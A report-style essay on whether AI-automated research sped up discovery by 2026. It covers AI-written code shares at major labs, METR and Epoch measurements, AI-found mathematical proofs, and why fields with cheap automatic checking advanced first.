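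Coey's most convincing point is that inventors aim at the tasks that hold production back, because they can earn most there, rather than spreading their effort evenly over all tasks. Allen's explanation of the Industrial Revolution rests on the same reasoning. Weak links strengthen this incentive because firms pay more for a task as it becomes scarcer, so the tasks that slow growth most are also the ones inventors would most like to automate. Jones and Tonetti leave this incentive out by assuming that a single stock of ideas improves all machines, which makes their forecasts too slow. How much too slow depends on whether more funding can get the hard tasks automated, and decades of well-funded work on self-driving cars suggest that it sometimes can't do so quickly.

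Coey would also add digital workers, whose numbers grow as firms invest in them. This changes less than it seems to, because Jones and Tonetti already let firms use machines instead of people for any task that machines can do, and a digital worker is a machine that can do many tasks. The question is still how soon machines will be able to do all of them.

In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects robots that can do general work as well as a typical person by about 2030, and economic growth of at least 30% by 2040. By his reading, such robots arrive in the 2040s or later in Jones and Tonetti's slow scenario, which would explain nearly all of the difference between the two forecasts. Once people are no longer the weak link, a low elasticity of substitution (σ) between human tasks no longer matters, and energy and other physical inputs limit growth instead.

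He fairly objects that the data end between 2017 and 2023, when hardly any of today's AI had reached the economy. But his own evidence is about mental work. He cites tests by the research organisation METR, which show AI completing longer and longer tasks, and assumes that physical work will follow. METR's tests mostly involve software, where AI gets quick feedback on its mistakes and can make thousands of attempts. A robot that wires a house or calms a confused patient gets far fewer attempts, and a mistake can injure someone.

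Past predictions of this kind have often been too early. Jones recalls that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists than there were then, and they earn more, because reading scans is only one of their tasks. This is a good reason to doubt that AI will replace workers in an occupation as soon as it masters their most visible task, but a weaker reason to doubt that robots able to learn any of their tasks would replace them, because no such robots existed in 2016.

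Growth figures will be slow to show which model is closer to the truth. In Jones and Tonetti's business scenario, income in 2040 is only 4% above trend, a gap that an ordinary recession or a revision of the statistics could hide. The share of tasks that robots and AI do without help, and the wages of the people who do the remaining tasks, would show this much sooner.

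## Has automated research sped up discovery so far?

In 2026, AI companies began to publish how much of their own research AI does without help, and that share has risen very fast. The evidence that this has sped up AI progress is weaker and varies by company. In mathematics, AI has clearly sped up discovery. The wider economy has far more new code but only somewhat more new software, and world output is still growing by about 3% a year.

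### How much of the research AI does

Claude models wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code the company approved in January 2025 and more than 80% by May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. AI wrote 25% of Google's new code in October 2024, 50% a year later and then 75%, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code*.

These shares are a poor guide to productivity. When Anthropic's chief executive said that AI was writing 90% of the company's code, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputed the figure and guessed that even such a share would make engineers less than twice as productive. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the real gain. In March it polled 130 of its research staff. The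 median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview, then the company's best model, as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

A July 2026 note from METR suggests why the amount of code written overstates how much AI helps. AI may use more than twice as many lines as a person to do the same thing. It may also speed people up twentyfold on code that nobody would have written before and that is worth only 5–20% as much as ordinary code. At a tenth of the value, twenty times as much code is worth only twice as much. For the same reason, a METR survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026 asked how much more value they created with AI rather than how much faster they worked.

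The share of work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision is more informative. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that this share of the company's research and development work rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. It also proposes that other companies publish the same measures.

Google DeepMind's figures show how far apart the two kinds of measure can be. By September, AI was making 91.3% of the company's code changes, according to Huxiu, a Chinese business site, but only 11.9% of merge requests (sets of changes submitted for approval) needed fewer than three rounds of human instruction. In the other 88%, people set the direction, corrected the AI or rewrote parts of the code. That 88% includes very different amounts of human labour, since sending an AI four one-line instructions takes much less work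 than rewriting a module. The 11.9% can't be compared with Anthropic's 26% to tell which company has automated more, because the two figures measure different things.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures research effort. Until June 2026, the company's agents worked fewer hours in total than its research staff. By mid-August, they worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, and the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay. Researchers were also running more experiments each than at any time since records began in January 2025, although the company had far more computing power by then. Over the previous six months, people had still stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and agents did very little high-level planning.

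AI does best when people have set the goal. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI system. The average speed-up rose from about threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. In a more open-ended test, agents had to find a way for a weak model to supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's results and the best possible ones, using about $18,000 of computing. Two human researchers closed 23% in about a week. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

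Choosing what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic found 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed its models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do. Another Claude model, which could see how the work turned out, judged whether the AI or the researcher had chosen better. The best model won 51% of the comparisons in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The 64% doesn't mean that the model has better judgement than the researchers, because the test included only moments when a researcher had chosen badly. The improvement over five months is better evidence of progress, since the models faced the same moments.

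### Is AI progress getting faster?

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". The company's internal index of its models' abilities had risen at a steady rate, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). Its Argon model scored above that trend, but DeepMind attributed the gain to more computing power and organisational investment.

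By contrast, in an interview published on 29 November, DeepMind's chief Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement (AI that helps to build its successors) a major factor in the company's recent gains. He did not claim that the process runs without people. Google had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) and Faisal's *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (2026) both report the interview.

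Both statements can be true because research gets harder as it advances, so AI could do a large share of it and progress might still only keep its old pace. Four releases in five weeks also don't show that abilities are growing faster, since a company can release several versions of one generation of model. DeepMind's October finding is better evidence than the releases about the pace up to then because it rests on a measured index, but it doesn't rule out a speed-up since.

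The best outside evidence on Anthropic is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Most of the METR staff who worked on it judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) left out the limit to well-specified tasks and described the company as developing AI twice as quickly.

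Nobody outside can check the judgement, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Even if the doubling is accurate, AI would not account for all of it, because a company growing as fast as Anthropic would also have had more staff and computers.

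Estimates differ on how much faster researchers must work to double the pace of AI progress, because progress also depends on computing power. If making researchers S times as fast makes progress S^a times as fast, where a is below 1, these estimates imply very different speed-ups in progress from a fourfold gain like the one Anthropic's staff reported.

| Estimate | Researcher speed-up needed to double AI progress | Pace of progress if researchers are 4 times as fast |
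|---|---|---|
| METR's July note | 3.5 times | 2.2 times |
| Redwood Research | 5 times | 1.8 times |
| Anthropic, as Redwood reads it | about 40 times | 1.3 times |

All three estimates are guesses or rough models. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* finds Anthropic's estimate far too high and the fourfold gain doubtful. The disagreement explains how Anthropic can truthfully report that its workforce is several times as productive but its progress has not doubled.

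Tests of finished models avoid this problem because they measure what the research achieved. Epoch AI combines many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174. The previous record was 169, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released about two months earlier. A five-point gain normally takes about four months, so the new score was above the trend. By 17 November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied Claude Fable 5.2.

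A similar jump in April shows why one high score is weak evidence of a new pace. Anthropic calculated that its progress on the index had sped up from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year if the change began with its model Opus 4.5, but from 15.7 to 67.4 if it began with Opus 4.6. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates from Anthropic's graph that Mythos Preview scored about 161, and suggests that the jump may be temporary because the model belonged to a new, larger class. From there, the best score would have reached about 200 by early November at 67.4 points a year, 178 at 28.8, and 170 at the old rate. The actual best score was 174, halfway between the two lower projections, although Anthropic's scores and Epoch's may not be exactly comparable.

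Anthropic also says that the length of the tasks AI can reliably complete has been doubling every four months, compared with every seven months before. The three models it gives as examples don't show this speed-up. In March 2024 Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks that take a person four minutes. A year later Sonnet 3.7 could complete tasks that take an hour and a half, and a year after that Opus 4.6 could complete 12-hour tasks. Task length rose 22-fold in the first year and eightfold in the second. Opus 3 may have been unusually weak at such tasks for its time, so the claim depends on the many other models in the data.

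Models are also becoming harder to measure as they improve. METR could say only that Mythos Preview worked for "at least" 16 hours, because it was running out of longer tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) give this difficulty as much prominence as the rapid improvement. If AI progress did accelerate sharply, the tests might show it later than most other evidence.

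In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that better algorithms, not larger training runs, account for most of the recent growth in models' abilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, and outsiders have usually overestimated the number. This helps the case for a software-driven intelligence explosion, which needs large gains without larger training runs.

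This isn't evidence that AI produced those gains. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), had already estimated that algorithms were becoming about six times as efficient each year, at a time when AI did little research on its own. Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Better algorithms come out of experiments, so a company could use less computing on its final training run and still need a great deal for the experiments that made the saving possible.

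### Mathematics and physics in the autumn of 2026

The results in mathematics are much clearer. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water flow, and mathematicians had long wondered whether a smooth flow could reach infinite speed. On 8 September OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that it can, if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to Live Science. That is 880,000 agent-hours, or about 440 years of full-time human work, though many of the agents must have duplicated each other's work. On 20 November Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who dispute the credit for the September result, released a heavily AI-assisted proof that needs no outside force. Terence Tao described it on his blog that month.

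Other famous problems fell within weeks.

- On 6 October OpenAI released hundreds of results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. It implies that for many problems of finding the best arrangement, doing even slightly better than the standard approximate methods is as hard as solving them exactly.
- On 18 October its models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, and a day later they had a version that a computer could check. The result also settles the Kakeya conjecture, about how little room one needs to turn a needle, in every dimension. Human mathematicians had settled it in three dimensions only in 2025.
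- On 24 November OpenAI released solutions to what the researcher Sophie Huiberts calls the two big open problems in optimisation. One is a new kind of efficient method for linear programming, which firms use to plan production and transport.
- Also in November, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are spread and dates from 1859.

Mathematicians had worked on most of these problems for decades, so solving them within a few months was an enormous speed-up. The work also went beyond combining known methods. Scott Aaronson, in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, as saying that the proof uses a completely new construction. This is further evidence against Walker's view that AI will mainly exploit published work.

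A list of solved problems leaves out the failures. Earlier in the year, Google DeepMind tested its Gemini Deep Think model on 700 open problems, and The Decoder thought the full results made the model's best-known successes look less impressive. P versus NP, the question of whether every problem with easily checked answers is also easy to solve, was still open in early December. Aaronson now thinks a proof is not far off, but Lance Fortnow, another complexity theorist, doesn't expect to see one in his lifetime.

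One test in physics has a known number of attempts. For TheoPhysEval, Chandra and colleagues (October 2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, each of which would typically take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the final answers right, at an average cost of under $3. Several of its answers looked wrong at first, but the physicists then found that the mistakes were in their own solutions.

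So a physicist could buy roughly 50 days of expert calculation for less than $150. But people had already defined each problem and knew that it had an answer. The test measures how cheaply AI can carry out one step in research. A physicist who spends a tenth of the week on such calculations would work at most about 11% faster if AI did them instantly.

### More code, but few more programs

Software should show gains early, because programmers adopted AI before almost anyone else and can deliver their product over the internet. DX's *How much does AI impact development speed?* reports that in a 2024 trial at Google, developers with AI finished a set task in 96 minutes on average, compared with 114 for those without. The researchers estimated a speed-up of about 21%, with a wide margin of error. Tools have improved a lot since then. Anthropic found that the share of projects on the code-sharing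 site GitHub with signs of coding agents more than doubled after late 2025, and that users of its own agent spent an average of 20 hours a week with it.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. MIT Sloan describes their work in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). The weak-link arithmetic makes this unsurprising. If coding took up 36% of the work behind a release, and AI made it 2.8 times as fast while everything else stayed the same, releases would rise by

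1 / (0.36/2.8 + 0.64) − 1 ≈ 30%

The 36% share is only the value that fits, and 180% was the largest effect they found. At that share, even infinitely fast coding would raise releases by only 56%, because people would still have to decide what to build, test it and persuade somebody to use it.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. The number of proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the firm later reversed no larger a share of them than before. This is good evidence that the extra code worked, but weaker evidence that the firm gained twice as much from its developers, because staff under such an order have a reason to split their work into smaller changes, and code can work without being worth much.

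Surveys of whole organisations are less conclusive. In 2024, Google's DORA research programme found that organisations that used 25% more AI delivered software 1.5% more slowly and 7.2% less reliably. Its 2025 survey, which had 5,000 respondents and used a different method, produced significantly different results, according to TechTarget. Firms may need time to reorganise around AI, as they did with steam and computers.

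### Why fields with cheap checking moved first

Models improved quickly at mathematics and coding because, as Chan and colleagues noted, a computer could immediately check the answers they gave in training. Quick, easy checking matters just as much after training, when AI searches for something new.

Suppose each AI attempt at a problem costs $3 and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. If a computer can check each attempt for a cent, a success costs about $3,000 on average. If an expert has to spend a day checking each attempt, at $500 a day, a success costs about $503,000, and nearly all of that goes to checking failed attempts. Cutting the cost of an attempt to 30 cents would reduce the cost of a success by about 90% with automatic checking, but by only about half a percent with expert checking. Cheap, unreliable AI is therefore far more useful in fields where results can be checked automatically.

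This is probably why OpenAI could set 10,000 agents on one problem. It also helps explain why AI has done more for mathematics than for fields where people still have to check its papers. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) treats checking AI-generated ideas as the most urgent problem for science funders. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which covers 2025, described systems that make discoveries with little human guidance as the least mature use of AI in science. By the following autumn, that description was out of date for mathematics, but much less so for chemistry or medicine.

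AI research falls in between, because small experiments take few resources to check but large ones take many. That fits a year in which AI wrote most of the companies' code and made some training code 52 times as fast, but there was no agreement that the models themselves were improving faster.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends that companies report the extent of automation separately from its effects on progress and on human oversight. The events of 2026 support this recommendation, because anyone judging only by the share of AI-written code would have expected a far larger effect on progress than anyone has measured.

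### What the historical explanations would have predicted

Kremer's theory that more people have more ideas predicts that discovery speeds up most where AI adds the most researchers. If OpenAI's agents counted as people, its research effort in August would have been 4.1 times what its staff could supply alone. If the pace of discovery grows with the square root of effort (λ = 0.5), it would roughly double. METR judged the speed-up at Anthropic to be about that large, and DeepMind found a smaller one for itself. An agent's day may be worth much less than a person's, or sometimes more, so these figures are compatible with the theory but can't be used to test it.

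The best-known proofs of autumn 2026 came mostly from one company with thousands of agents, so the amount of computing mattered more that year than access to what others had written. Language models could have been expected to help remote researchers most, because they give a mathematician at a small university access to the whole literature. When letters became cheap to send, places far from the centres of invention gained most.

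Dependence on instruments predicts the order in which fields sped up better than any other historical cause. Mathematics, which needs almost no instruments, sped up first, followed closely by theoretical physics, while laboratory biology has lagged. Ease of checking predicts nearly the same order, because results in fields that need instruments are usually also slow to check. Software helps distinguish the two causes. Programmers need no special instruments, yet releases rose by only 30%. They can test their code automatically, but they can't automatically check whether anybody wants the program.

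David's account of patronage helps to explain which discoveries the companies published, but it predicts little about how fast they made them.

As Allen's reasoning about prices implies, the companies put their effort into automating the work of well-paid researchers and programmers. His reasoning doesn't explain the companies' work on mathematics, since few mathematicians are expensive, unless the fame of the problems made solving them cheap advertising.

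There has hardly been time to test Mokyr's explanation. In his account, new theory raises output only when people with practical skill can use it, so a proof about infinite speeds in a fluid should do nothing for growth by itself. The new method for linear programming would be a better test, because airlines, refineries and delivery firms solve such problems every day. But their software is already fast in practice, and the method may matter only to theorists.
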